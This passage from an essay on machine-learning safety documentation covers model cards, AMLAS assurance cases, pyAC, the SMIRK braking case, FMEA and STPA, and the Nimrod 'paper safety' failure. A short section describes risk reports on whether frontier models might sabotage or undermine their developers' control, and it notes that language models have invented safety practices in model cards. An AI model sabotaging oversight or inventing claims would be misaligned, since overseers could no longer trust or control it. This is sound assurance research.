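Language models offer a harder test, because a first draft now costs almost nothing. The four explanations predict different results:

| Main obstacle | What should happen when drafts are nearly free |
|---|---|
| Tools | Nearly every model soon has a full and current card |
| Incentives | More cards, but few people check them, and sections that need new tests stay empty |
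| Culture | More cards, with generic text about risks that their authors see nothing wrong with |
| Poor fit | More descriptive documents, but little effect on decisions about safety |

The share of Hugging Face models with a card hasn't jumped. Laufer and colleagues found a card for 67% of models in 2025, and Bajcsy and Keyrouz's figures for December 2025 also come to about 67%, although the site had grown by over 400,000 models in between. Roughly two thirds of the new models must therefore have had a card. Many of the models without one are probably private experiments that don't need it, and a few months is a short time, but one would expect the share to have risen if the labour of writing had been the only thing holding people back.

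Generating documentation by default seems to matter more than making documentation tools available. Phrases that mark a model card as automatically generated appear in the cards of fine-tuned models, but not in those of merged or compressed models. Laufer and colleagues infer that some training programs write a card automatically, while the programs for merging and compressing don't. This is good evidence that tools affect whether a card exists, but much weaker evidence that they improve its contents, since derived models tend to have short cards.

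Thin, generic cards are consistent with both the incentive and the culture explanations. Counting files can't distinguish between these explanations or test the prediction about poor fit.

Automatic drafting also leaves more work than it appears to. In the MCGenie cards that contained errors, the jury found an average of 1.4 wrong sections out of 34. To find them, someone has to check all 34 against the code, the data and the paper, and gets no more credit for this than they used to get for writing the card.

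## Assurance cases made by data teams

A model card consists mostly of facts, so a language model with the right files can fill in much of it. An assurance case needs the same facts, but its author also has to choose a claim, divide it into subclaims, and explain why the evidence is enough to support them.

Suppose the sign classifier's answers match 98% of the labels in a set of daylight test photographs. A data team can report this in one line on a model card, but anyone writing an assurance case first has to decide what the figure should show. "The classifier reads at least 97% of signs correctly by day" is easy to test, but someone has to explain why 97% is good enough for the car. "The classifier never makes the car speed" is closer to what a passenger cares about, but testing the classifier alone can't establish it, because it also depends on the rest of the car and on the driver.

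An author who settles on the 97% must work out what else has to be true, for instance that the labels are right. If the author forgets about the labels, the test results won't reveal the omission. The author also has to judge how much evidence is enough. Ten thousand photographs may be plenty for estimating average accuracy, but far too few for estimating accuracy on a rare sign that appears in twelve of them.

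Few people could do all of this alone. The safety engineer knows what the car does after misreading a sign and how often such errors are acceptable, while the practitioner knows where the photographs came from, how the team trained the model and which signs it confuses.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), written at the University of York, explains how to build a safety case for a machine learning component while developing it. The method has six stages, which contain 17 activities and involve 34 items, from requirements and datasets to test logs. Each stage ends with an argument pattern, a ready-made set of claims with gaps for the details of a particular system. The patterns largely break the safety claim into smaller ones, but the team still has to fill the gaps and defend what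 it puts there.

Stage 1 sets the scope, and most of the information comes from the safety engineer. The hazard analysis of the whole car has already produced safety requirements, and the engineer now decides which of them the classifier must help meet. If the car also gets speed limits from a map, the engineer can demand less of the classifier. The requirement shouldn't mention any machine learning measure yet. For the sign classifier, the requirement might be that it must not report a higher limit than the sign shows. The pattern contains an explicit assumption that the engineer has allocated the requirements correctly. The evidence for this belongs in the safety case for the car, so the data team doesn't have to provide it.

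In stage 2, the team turns this into something measurable. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car must identify pedestrians in their correct position, so the box the model draws around a pedestrian must be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. They also point out that reading a 40 mph sign as 30 matters less than reading it as 70. The sign classifier should therefore have a separate, stricter limit for upward misreadings, as well as a target for average accuracy. This stage is hard to do without both occupations, because the practitioner knows what can be measured and the safety engineer knows which errors are dangerous. Domain experts then review the requirements, or the team tests them in a simulator.

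In Stage 3, the team specifies how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be, collects it, and checks whether it meets the specification. One example is a road sign system. With 43 types of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, there are 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. The sign classifier's 10,000 test photographs couldn't cover them all even if each showed a different combination. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems will have such gaps, but the team has to find them and explain why they are tolerable.

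The team needs separate datasets for development, for its own tests and for verification. The people who collect the verification data should be trying to make the model fail, and they must keep that data hidden from the developers. The team also logs its decisions about collecting and processing the data, so that a safety engineer can find out, for example, whether somebody threw out blurred photographs of signs.

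In Stage 4, practitioners train models and compare them on test data, as they usually do. They must also record the reasons for their main decisions, such as the type of model, its settings and the software used to build it. Reporting that they tried five models and kept the best would not be enough, because the best model depends on which errors matter most. If one model is better at reading speed limits and another at reading warning signs, somebody has to choose between them and justify the choice.

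In stage 5, people who are sufficiently independent of the developers verify the chosen model. They must check every safety requirement by testing, mathematical proof or both, and report the results in terms a safety engineer can use. Hawkins and colleagues mention proofs that a model's answer stays the same if no pixel value changes by more than 0.06. Such a proof is valid, but an engineer can't use it to judge how rain affects the model's answers.

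In stage 6, the team puts the model into the car. The team keeps a log of the mistakes it expects from the model, so that other parts of the car can compensate for them. For example, the car might ignore a speed limit that appears in only one video frame. While driving, the car must also check that the assumptions behind the assurance case still hold. If the case covers only daylight, the car has to detect when it gets dark and stop relying on the classifier. The team has to repeat this stage for every update, including the change from version 3 to version 4.

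AMLAS leaves some parts of the argument unfinished. For instance, the patterns include a claim that the test equipment sufficiently resembles the real system, but the guidance doesn't explain how to support it. The 2021 version also came out before the planned case studies had been done. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) discusses later applications in healthcare, cars and aerospace.

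The order of the stages suits models that learn from a fixed collection of labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the method to models that learn by trial and error, with a delivery vehicle as the running example. The reward that the team designs in stage 4 affects which situations the vehicle explores, and therefore the data that the team was supposed to have finalised in stage 3.

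### pyAC: an argument in notebooks

A data scientist might agree with all of this and still have nowhere convenient to do it, since the usual programs for writing assurance cases are made for safety engineers. Jöckel and colleagues, who include Hawkins, designed pyAC to solve this problem. Whereas DocML puts a model card into a notebook, pyAC puts part of an assurance case there. It has three main building blocks:

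- A claim has its own notebook, which states the context and assumptions. It also contains either a strategy for dividing the claim into subclaims or links to the evidence for it.
- A measure is a way of obtaining evidence, such as finding and correcting wrong labels.
- A blueprint is a notebook with step-by-step instructions and code for carrying out a measure. The data scientist runs it on a particular dataset and adds a conclusion about what the result contributes to the claim.

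Separating measures from blueprints could save a lot of work. Whoever writes a blueprint has to justify why its method can support the claim. A data scientist who later uses the blueprint can rely on that justification and only has to interpret the result. pyAC also tracks which versions of the data and model produced the evidence.

Jöckel and colleagues describe two ways to pass the results to the safety engineer's software. In one, the safety engineer breaks the claim down completely, and the data scientist supplies evidence for the smallest subclaims. In the other, the safety engineer hands over a broader claim, such as that the test data is good enough, and the data scientist breaks it down in pyAC. The data scientist then does more of the arguing, but is also more likely to consider the labels. In both cases, an assessor can read the notebook as a web page or PDF, or run the code again.

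Jöckel and colleagues demonstrate pyAC on traffic sign images with possibly incorrect labels, but they don't test it with users. DocML's trial had only 16 participants, but it showed how they used the tool. Integrating pyAC with specific safety programs was still only planned in 2023. The demonstration shows that a notebook can hold an argument. Users still have to come up with the justifications themselves, and whether ordinary data scientists would write good arguments remains untested.

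### A claim that depends on the labels

The sign classifier can show how this would work (all the figures are invented). The test set has 10,000 daylight photographs, and the classifier's answer matches the label on 9,800 of them. The team wants to make this claim:

> By day, the classifier reads at least 97% of the signs in the test set correctly.

A score of 98% seems to leave some room. But suppose that 1.5% of the labels, or 150, are wrong, and nobody knows which ones. The true score then lies between two extremes:

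- At worst, the classifier agreed with all 150 wrong labels. It read 9,800 − 150 = 9,650 signs correctly, or 96.5%.
- At best, all 150 wrong labels are among the 200 photographs on which the classifier disagreed with the label, and it was right every time. It read 9,800 + 150 = 9,950 signs correctly, or 99.5%.

The claim requires 9,700 correct readings, so the evidence doesn't support it yet, though it might still be true. The team now needs to find the mislabeled photographs and check the classifier's output on them.

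The blueprint in Jöckel and colleagues' demonstration uses confident learning, a technique that compares the labels with a model's predictions and lists the labels that look suspicious. A person then checks the listed labels and corrects them where necessary. Suppose the team finds all 150 errors, with one of these two results:

| On the 150 photographs with wrong labels | Scattered slips | One repeated mistake |
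|---|---|---|
| Classifier agreed with the wrong label | 40 | 130 |
| Classifier read the sign correctly | 100 | 15 |
| Classifier gave a different wrong answer | 10 | 5 |
| Correct readings in the whole set | 9,860 (98.6%) | 9,685 (96.85%) |
| Claim of at least 97% | Supported | False |

If the errors were isolated mistakes, the data scientist can write in the notebook that the claim holds because version 4 correctly reads 98.6% of the signs in the corrected test set. If they were a repeated mistake, the team has to improve the model or lower the claim to 96%. The model card would have listed 98% in either case. The data scientist can't decide alone whether 96% is acceptable, because that depends on how the car responds to a misread sign.

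Repeated mistakes are also the errors that confident learning is most likely to miss. If the same person labelled the training and test photographs and always confused two signs, the model will have learned the same confusion. Its predictions will match the wrong labels, so nothing will look suspicious. A second person who labels some of the photographs independently would be a better check.

How people settle on a label can matter too. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which three specialists labelled the images first by majority vote and later by resolving their disagreements. With the second set of labels, the same model made 30% fewer errors.

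A real team would also rarely know that exactly 1.5% of its labels were wrong. If it checked a random 1,000 labels and found 15 errors, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.5%, and the lower end of the range would fall to 95.5%. Even a fully corrected score applies only to these 10,000 photographs. To make a claim about German roads, the team would need separate evidence that the photographs are representative of those roads.

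### What a complete case involved

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* gives an unusually full account of what happens when a team does all of this. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians with a camera and radar. The ten authors, from a research institute, a university and four Swedish engineering companies, built the system and a safety case for its machine learning component. They believed they were the first people other than the developers of AMLAS to use it comprehensively, though they invited those developers to give them a workshop.

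The project took two years, but that includes building the system, so it is a poor measure of how long the safety case alone took. Still, the task was deliberately small. SMIRK only brakes, only for pedestrians, and only on simulated country roads, yet its safety case required all 34 AMLAS items and 185 gigabytes of data. The team also held two formal inspections, one of the system requirements and one of the data. Reviewers studied the documents individually for two weeks, met to compare findings, and later checked whether the problems had been fixed.

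The team began with a prototype and introduced AMLAS afterwards. It found that the early, informal work made the later safety engineering faster. This should encourage practitioners, who usually start by experimenting in notebooks and can't specify everything in advance.

Choosing the claims proved as important as testing them. The main safety requirement was that SMIRK should start to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian was imminent. It started to brake in all 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car had slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second when it hit them. SMIRK still met the requirement, which was about starting to brake, but a claim that it prevents collisions would have been false. The team's claim is defensible, since no brakes can prevent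 every collision, but a hurried reader could easily take it to mean more than it does.

Setting the numerical targets also required judgement. One target required the detector to recognise 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres. The team took the 93% from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance and validated it empirically. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but a manufacturer would have to explain to a regulator why missing 7% of pedestrians was acceptable.

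The detector alone failed one of its requirements because it reported too many pedestrians who weren't there, which could make the car brake suddenly for no reason. This confirmed the need for a filter that the team had designed as the project's main contribution, and which rejects objects unlike anything in the training data. Here is its effect on the independent verification images:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the filter |
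|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Pedestrians missed, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |

The filter solved the problem of false alarms but made the problem of missed pedestrians about 18 times worse, because it also rejected some real pedestrians. Both figures are within their limits, so the combined system passes. The safety case shows that the team accepted more missed pedestrians in exchange for fewer false alarms, so readers can judge whether that was a good trade. With the filter, the detector missed 226 of 1,031 partly hidden pedestrians (22%), a weakness hidden by the averages. The team had predicted that such pedestrians would be difficult and recorded the problem in its log of erroneous behaviour.

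Some of the difficulties would be familiar to any data team. The members spent a lot of time agreeing on what counted as a false detection, because the standard measure counts a detection as false if the box is badly drawn, even when the pedestrian is real. They also had to decide what the data should contain. They based the mix of simulated pedestrians roughly on fatal accidents in Sweden, but raised the share of women from 31% to 37.5% to reduce a possible gender bias.

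SMIRK's images came from a simulator that tracks every pedestrian's position, so the labels were automatically correct. A team using real photographs would also face the major problem of checking its labels. But the simulator only showed objects that somebody had programmed into it, so the detector encountered very few of the strange objects it might mistake for a person.

Legal worries were harder to solve. The companies were very reluctant to put their names on anything that might suggest liability. To continue, the project had to remove most traces of who had contributed what, and add warnings that nobody should use SMIRK in a real car. Without those names, a reader can't easily judge the expertise behind each part, which makes the safety case less useful. A company with a product on the road would have more to fear than these participants, who were volunteers in a publicly supported research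 project about a simulated car.

### Templates and language models

Much of the recent research tries to give teams a starting point. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims, arguments and evidence into types and combines them into templates. A comparative argument, for example, might be that a new system is no more dangerous than the one it replaces. This helps when nobody knows what the correct answer is, as in the paper's case study of an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts. For the sign classifier, it would mean comparing the model with human drivers or with version 3. The comparison is only useful if the older system was safe enough, which the template can't establish.

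New templates can also draw attention to hazards that older ones overlook. Some experimental driving systems accept spoken or written instructions from the passenger, who might tell the car to reverse while someone is standing behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* provides one argument pattern for refusing dangerous instructions and another for following safe ones. It considers nine driving situations, such as overtaking and turning at an intersection, and uses the patterns to build a safety case for a system called SimLingo. A team that reuses the patterns gets a good list of situations to consider, but still needs its own evidence that the car refuses dangerous instructions in each one.

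Arguments also need somewhere to record objections. Safety engineers call an objection that would undermine a claim a defeater. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers and found that teams document defeaters inconsistently, so later reviewers often can't tell why somebody raised an objection or how the team answered it. Their solution is a short form partly inspired by model cards. For the label problem, it might look like this (again with invented details):

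| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is the objection? | A second labeller disagreed with 15 of 1,000 test labels |
| Who raised it? | A data scientist, with a driving instructor as the second labeller |
| When? | While checking the data for version 4 |
| Where does it apply? | Daylight test photographs |
| Why does it matter? | True accuracy could be below the 97% claimed |
| How will the team resolve it? | Check all the labels and score the model again; repeat when new photographs arrive |

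A practitioner could fill in this form without knowing how to write an assurance case, so it is a promising way to get evidence from the data team into the safety engineer's argument. But many practitioners leave much of a model card blank, and they might do the same with this form. Gohar and colleagues applied it to two systems themselves and left user studies for later.

Language models might take over more of the work of creating and maintaining safety cases. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions a safety case for an air traffic control system that may exceed 500 pages and refers to nearly 400 other documents. Doing this work by hand can take several months for a large case. Researchers have already tried using language models to draft cases, translate them into formal logic and suggest defeaters.

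Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could review a finished assurance case. They turned established review criteria into precise rules for prompts and gave four models several cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found and described some real problems, but they also reported some that didn't exist and made comments too general to act on. Yu and colleagues conclude that human reviewers are still necessary.

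These models are well over a year old, and current ones would probably do better. Even a more capable model couldn't determine from the text alone whether the labels are correct. It could flag that the argument depends on the labels and that nobody has provided evidence about them, which would be very useful to a team that had forgotten to. Human reviewers also have trouble. As Yu and colleagues note, they often know much less about the system than its developers do, and a large case can lead them to focus on its presentation.

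Using a language model to draft a safety case seems riskier than using one to review it, because a false statement of support may go unnoticed, while a false objection wastes some of the team's time. Language models have already invented safety practices when filling in model cards, and a model could just as easily claim falsely in a safety case that experts had checked the labels.

### Specialists at the large AI developers

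The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models have begun to write arguments of this kind, usually under other names. Their claims are much broader than a claim about road signs. A company might argue that its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, or that the model is unlikely to undermine its developers' control.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in *International AI Safety Report* that, as of November 2025, at least 12 companies had published frameworks describing how they will test and control their most capable models. Several leading developers referred to safety cases in these frameworks, and used them or similar analyses to justify their safeguards once a model had reached a certain level of dangerous ability. But Bengio and colleagues found that adoption was limited and inconsistent, and that experts disagreed about whether safety cases suited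 such models. They also cited an analysis of 20 organizations, few of which fully disclosed their methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls worked.

The clearest example is *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic published in October 2025 as practice for obligations that its own safety policy might later impose. Bowman and colleagues argue that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Like a safety case, the report states a conclusion that readers can dispute.

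A typical company divides the work quite differently. The report had four named authors and appeared on the blog of Anthropic's alignment science team, which studies how to make models behave as intended. Two other people reviewed it internally, and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed it from outside. These people work on such questions for a living. An ordinary data team would have to write its argument between experiments, with no one nearby who had written one before.

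According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its conclusion would also apply to future models within a stated scope. The sign team could similarly specify which changes its argument covers when the model is retrained. Adding more photographs of the same kind might be acceptable, while a new camera would require a new argument. The team wouldn't have to rewrite the whole argument for each version, but somebody would have to check that the new version was within the scope.

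For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers had access to an unredacted report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. They thought it generally presented the evidence clearly, but that more analysis would improve it in places. Their review also covers what Anthropic redacted for the public version. Readers of that version can't check the redacted parts, so they have to rely on METR.

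By August 2026 Anthropic's Risk Report had grown to 186 pages. It covered misalignment (the risk that a model would act against its developers' intentions), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

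## The argument that not adopting is reasonable

Poor incentives, an unhelpful culture and awkward tools could all explain why practitioners don't write safety engineering documents, but practitioners might also have good reasons not to. Safety engineering methods may not fit much of machine learning, in which case a team that used them would only produce guesses formatted as an analysis. There is also little proof that the documents make systems safer, and they can do harm when people treat writing them as a substitute for making the system safe.

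### How FMEA and STPA work

The argument about fit mostly concerns hazard analysis, so it depends on what each method asks people to do. FMEA, as Rismani and colleagues describe it, has seven steps:

1. List everything the system has to do, or every step in a process.
2. For each item, list the ways it could go wrong, called failure modes.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
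4. Find the cause and score how likely it is to occur, again from 1 to 10.
5. List the controls, meaning the ways somebody could notice the failure, and give a detection score from 1 to 10.
6. Multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number.
7. Decide what to do about each failure, starting with the highest numbers.

The detection score is easy to get wrong. By the usual convention, a high score means the failure is hard to detect, since a hidden failure is more dangerous. In the paper on the interviews, the printed scale runs the other way, so a failure everyone would notice gets a 10.

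Suppose the team behind the sign classifier compares two misreadings (the scores are invented). If the car reads a limit of 20 as 70, it may speed up near pedestrians before the driver reacts. If it reads 50 as 30, it slows down for no reason and the car behind has to brake, but the driver notices at once. The scores are in the order severity, occurrence, detection:

| Scoring | 20 read as 70 | 50 read as 30 |
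|---|---|---|
| The team's first guesses | 9 × 4 × 7 = 252 | 6 × 7 × 3 = 126 |
| Occurrence and detection each off by one point | 9 × 3 × 6 = 162 | 6 × 8 × 4 = 192 |
| First guesses, but with the detection scale reversed | 9 × 4 × 4 = 144 | 6 × 7 × 8 = 336 |

The first guesses make the speeding car twice as urgent as the slow one. An error of one point in each of the four less certain scores, or reading the detection scale backwards, is enough to reverse the ranking. The sign team can avoid some of the guessing by counting how often the classifier makes each mistake on test photographs. A team that can't count anything has to guess all three scores, and multiplying them makes the guesses look more exact than they are.

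STPA starts from the harm and works back to the system. For the sign classifier, its four steps might go like this:

1. **Define the purpose.** The analysts list the people affected, what they could lose, and the hazards that could lead to such a loss. A pedestrian could lose their life, and the hazard is a car going too fast near people.
2. **Draw the control structure.** This diagram has an arrow for each control action and each piece of feedback. The driver switches the speed controller on and off, the speed controller sets the car's speed, and the classifier tells the speed controller what the signs say.
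3. **Look for unsafe control actions.** The analysts ask how each action could be dangerous if it is missing, wrong or badly timed. The speed controller might not slow the car at a new limit, might accelerate after a misreading, or might slow down only after passing the school.
4. **Describe loss scenarios.** These explain how each unsafe action could come about. Perhaps the speed controller gets no warning that the lens is dirty, and the driver assumes that the car has seen the sign.

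None of these steps requires a probability.

### The case that the methods don't fit

FMEA works best when the analysts know what the system is for, can divide it into separate functions, can score each failure, and can expect the system to stay the same for a while. A brake pump meets all four conditions. The sign classifier meets most of them, but each retraining produces a new version.

A general-purpose language model may meet none of these conditions. People use the same model to write code, draft letters and ask about medicines, so a wrong number could be fatal in one use and trivial in another. The model may have no separate part that deals with medicines. One research scientist told Rismani and colleagues that a model's functions are often spread across its internal representation, and that larger models no longer have the boundaries an evaluator needs. Another said that an evaluator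 may not know whether a future harm is "10% likely, 90% likely". The model is also likely to change, since its developer will replace it and other people may train it further.

A developer could try to limit a model to a known use by forbidding all others. Chae and colleagues found that this is rare and hard to enforce for models that anyone can download. Only 106 of the 500 model cards they examined mentioned an acceptable use policy. About 61% of the models came with standard open-source licences, whose broad grants of rights conflict with restrictions on use. Developers also often have no practical way to find out what people do with these models.

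It is also difficult to find what causes a model's behaviour. Many models learn partly from the output of other models, but their model cards rarely disclose this in a standard way. Chae and colleagues point out that a company building on such a model then can't tell where the model's safe behaviour comes from.

The people whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed about FMEA and STPA talked through the steps with machine learning systems in mind. They liked most of the steps but had doubts about nearly all of them:

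| Step | In its favour | Doubts |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA: functions | Can follow a product's uses or the stages of development | The model itself is hard to divide |
| FMEA: failure modes | Easy to name some, such as a chatbot that responds worse to poorer postcodes | No confidence of finding them all |
| FMEA: effects | Draws attention to impact | Whose interests count: the company's, the users' or society's? |
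| FMEA: causes and controls | Companies can change designs in response | Researchers are still working out what causes social harms |
| STPA: purpose | Starts with people and what they could lose | Needs careful judgement about values |
| STPA: control structure | Limits the search for problems | Hard to say where the system ends, for example with ecological harm |
| STPA: unsafe control actions | Gives a set list of ways an action can be unsafe | Most useful early, before the design is fixed |
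| STPA: loss scenarios | Too little time to discuss | Hard to know which causes to leave out |

An ethicist added that any diagram of a society has to use inadequate stand-ins for social phenomena. Many interviewees also wondered how either method could work for a system with no defined application, or with many. The interviewees were giving first impressions and had no expertise in safety engineering, so a trained analyst might be able to answer some of their objections. The question about undefined applications is harder to dismiss, because Rismani and colleagues agree that an analysis done for one context may not be valid in another.

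They also acknowledge that neither method can settle whether a technology is good for society. Someone could use FMEA to slightly improve the safety of a program that guesses people's gender, but that wouldn't answer the objection that nobody should automate such guesses.

### Analysing the product instead of the model

Some of the same researchers then tried the methods themselves on a general-purpose system. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) studied text-to-image models, which produce pictures from written descriptions. They analysed the preparation of the model's training data, a product that combines the model with filters for prompts and pictures, and a filmmaker's use of that product to draft a storyboard. They did not examine the model's internal workings.

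To learn how these worked, they interviewed eight people who had built, evaluated or managed such systems, and held workshops with 15 artists. They took the steps for preparing the data from the published data card of a model called Parti, so in this case a descriptive document supplied the starting point for a hazard analysis. The lead researcher spent 10 to 12 hours on each of the six analyses, which produced these results:

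| What they analysed | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters | 14 | 16 |
| Drafting a storyboard | 11 | 9 |

Some of these problems were well known, such as filters that let sexual images through. Others were new to the researchers. For instance, a filter meant to remove foreign words might also remove new English words. Many new words come from marginalized groups, so artists from those groups might be unable to get the pictures they want.

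STPA also exposed problems between teams that testing the model alone would not reveal. The people responsible for ethics might send their filtering requirements to the product team too late, and the product team might never see the results from the picture filter.

This is a good reply to much of the argument about fit. A product has a specific use even if its model has hundreds, and filters can be analysed as separate functions even if the model itself can't be divided into them. Retraining the model would make less of the work obsolete than one might expect, since the filters, teams and storyboard would mostly stay the same.

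The scores remain a weakness. Here are three that the researchers gave to a filter for sensitive data:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter removes no sensitive data | 10 | 4 | 2 | 80 |
| The filter misses some sensitive data | 9 | 7 | 5 | 315 |
| The filter also removes harmless data, leaving too little | 8 | 7 | 2 | 112 |

This time a high detection score means that a failure is hard to detect. The worst failure, a missing filter, ranks last, below a shortage of data, because the researchers assumed that developers would check for it before training. But a team that worked down the list would deal with the shortage of data before making sure that the filter worked.

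The study also doesn't show that the analyses made anything safer. The researchers compared their findings with published work, and admit that it's hard to validate predictions of failures that haven't happened yet. They did the analyses themselves, so the study is weak evidence of what a busy product team would find.

Their method also requires a separate analysis for each use of a model. The storyboard analysis covers one filmmaker with one client, so a hospital that used the same model to illustrate leaflets would need another. A company can reasonably analyse its own product, but a developer that releases a model to everyone can't analyse every product others might build with it. Rismani and colleagues found the inside of the model hard to divide into components or draw as a control structure, and were still working on that problem in 2023.

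### Whether the documents do any good

A practitioner who accepts that the methods could be adapted might still ask what the documents would achieve. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviewed 37 proposed forms of AI documentation and 22 publications with evidence about such documents in use. Only eight of the 37 proposals included such evidence. Many of the others included only a completed example, which shows that the form can be filled in but not that it helps anyone.

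The review identifies four ways in which documents could help, along with obstacles to each:

| How documents could help | What gets in the way |
|---|---|
| They tell later users what a dataset or model is suitable for | Writers in a hurry copy old text or leave questions blank |
| They help teams discuss risks with each other | Readers struggle with technical language, and often can't question developers at another company |
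| They prompt people to think about harm | Writers may not recognize the harm, or may have no power to prevent it |
| They improve development generally, for example by making people justify their choices | Documents kept apart from other work have little effect on it |

Winecoff and Bogen acknowledge that there is limited direct evidence that documentation improves outcomes. They chose publications for relevance rather than through a fixed search procedure, so they could have missed some. But they regard documentation as a foundation for governing AI, so they had good reason to report any strong evidence they found.

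Some findings about documentation are discouraging. In one study, people without technical training used documentation to assess a model's risks, and a significant proportion couldn't identify the model's basic purpose. Some published documents give the wrong licence, so a user who trusts them could violate the real one. Practitioners in one organization realized that people's identities are complicated, but the business still had them record race in a few mutually exclusive categories.

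The results were more encouraging in a study of Wikipedia communities, where people discussed their values and the design of an AI system while documenting it, and made more informed decisions as a result. This supports documentation as a shared activity, but is weaker evidence for a card that one person writes alone on the day of release.

### What a datasheet did for its readers

Boyd's experiment, described in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020), is the most direct test of the third route, which is to prompt people to think about harm. Heger and colleagues cited it in favour of datasheets. Boyd gave 23 people who worked with machine learning, eight of them students, a request from a fictional chain of jewellery shops. The chain wanted to detect faces on its security cameras, and later to recognize repeat offenders and "suspicious behavior".

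Each participant also received 171 photographs as a sample of the training data. Boyd had chosen them so that about 71% appeared to be of men and 89% of white people. Eleven participants, chosen at random, got a datasheet as well. They all had about 25 minutes to plan what to do, thinking aloud as they worked, and then answered questions that gradually came closer to the subject of ethics. Boyd recorded when each person first raised an ethical problem:

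| First mention of an ethical problem | With a datasheet (11) | Without (12) |
|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before a direct question | 1 | 3 |
| After a direct question about ethical or legal issues | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The first row favours datasheets, but the numbers are small. If datasheets made no difference, randomly splitting the same people would still produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 15% of the time. Only four of the seven were reading the datasheet when they first raised a problem. The person who never mentioned a problem had a datasheet but didn't open it.

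A sceptic could point to the other rows, where every participant without a datasheet identified a problem once the interviewer had asked some questions. Boyd suggests that simply asking technologists about ethics may help a lot, and asking a question takes seconds rather than the hours a datasheet requires. The experiment also took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when people may have been unusually alert to race and policing.

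However, practitioners can't learn from a question where the photographs came from or whether the people in them had agreed. The four participants who suggested replacing the dataset entirely all had a datasheet. Boyd thinks the extra detail may have given them the confidence to judge the data unsuitable. But the only participant who considered stopping the whole project had no datasheet. Few participants reached any decision without prompting, and nobody had to carry one out, so the experiment can't show whether a datasheet changes what a company builds.

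The study also tested an unusually frank datasheet, which stated that the source of the photographs was heavily male and white. One participant was still partly reassured by the datasheet's existence, reasoning that somebody had probably already discussed the concerns. This participant went on to read it critically, but a less careful reader might not have.

### When paperwork replaces safety work

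A document that reassures people without good reason can be worse than none. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had written with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave (2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review*, the report of an inquiry commissioned by the British government.

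The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the passages quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, but it missed the key dangers. The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the task became a box-ticking exercise. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* quotes the inquiry's verdict that the result was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". A data team whose model had run for a year without complaints could easily assume that it was safe too.

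MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* uses the Nimrod as an example of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it so. Safety researchers use the related term "safety clutter" for procedures and documents that pile up in the name of safety without making the work safer. An example would be requiring a practitioner to fill in the same risk form for a dozen harmless prototypes.

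Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, is a prominent critic of safety cases, which she examined in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Her best-known objection is that arguing for a system's safety encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A team that sets out to show that its sign classifier works by day may take all its photographs in good light and none facing a low sun. The regulator may then adopt the team's reasoning instead of trying to disprove it.

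Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that researchers have shown it to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists other complaints, including that people writing safety cases get too little guidance on building an argument and that the cases deal poorly with uncertainty.

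Defenders of safety cases can also cite the Nimrod inquiry. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports the inquiry's conclusion that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. The inquiry therefore condemned how people had produced this safety case more than the idea of having one. Lord Cullen had similarly said in a rail inquiry, quoted in Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, that safety cases were "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves".

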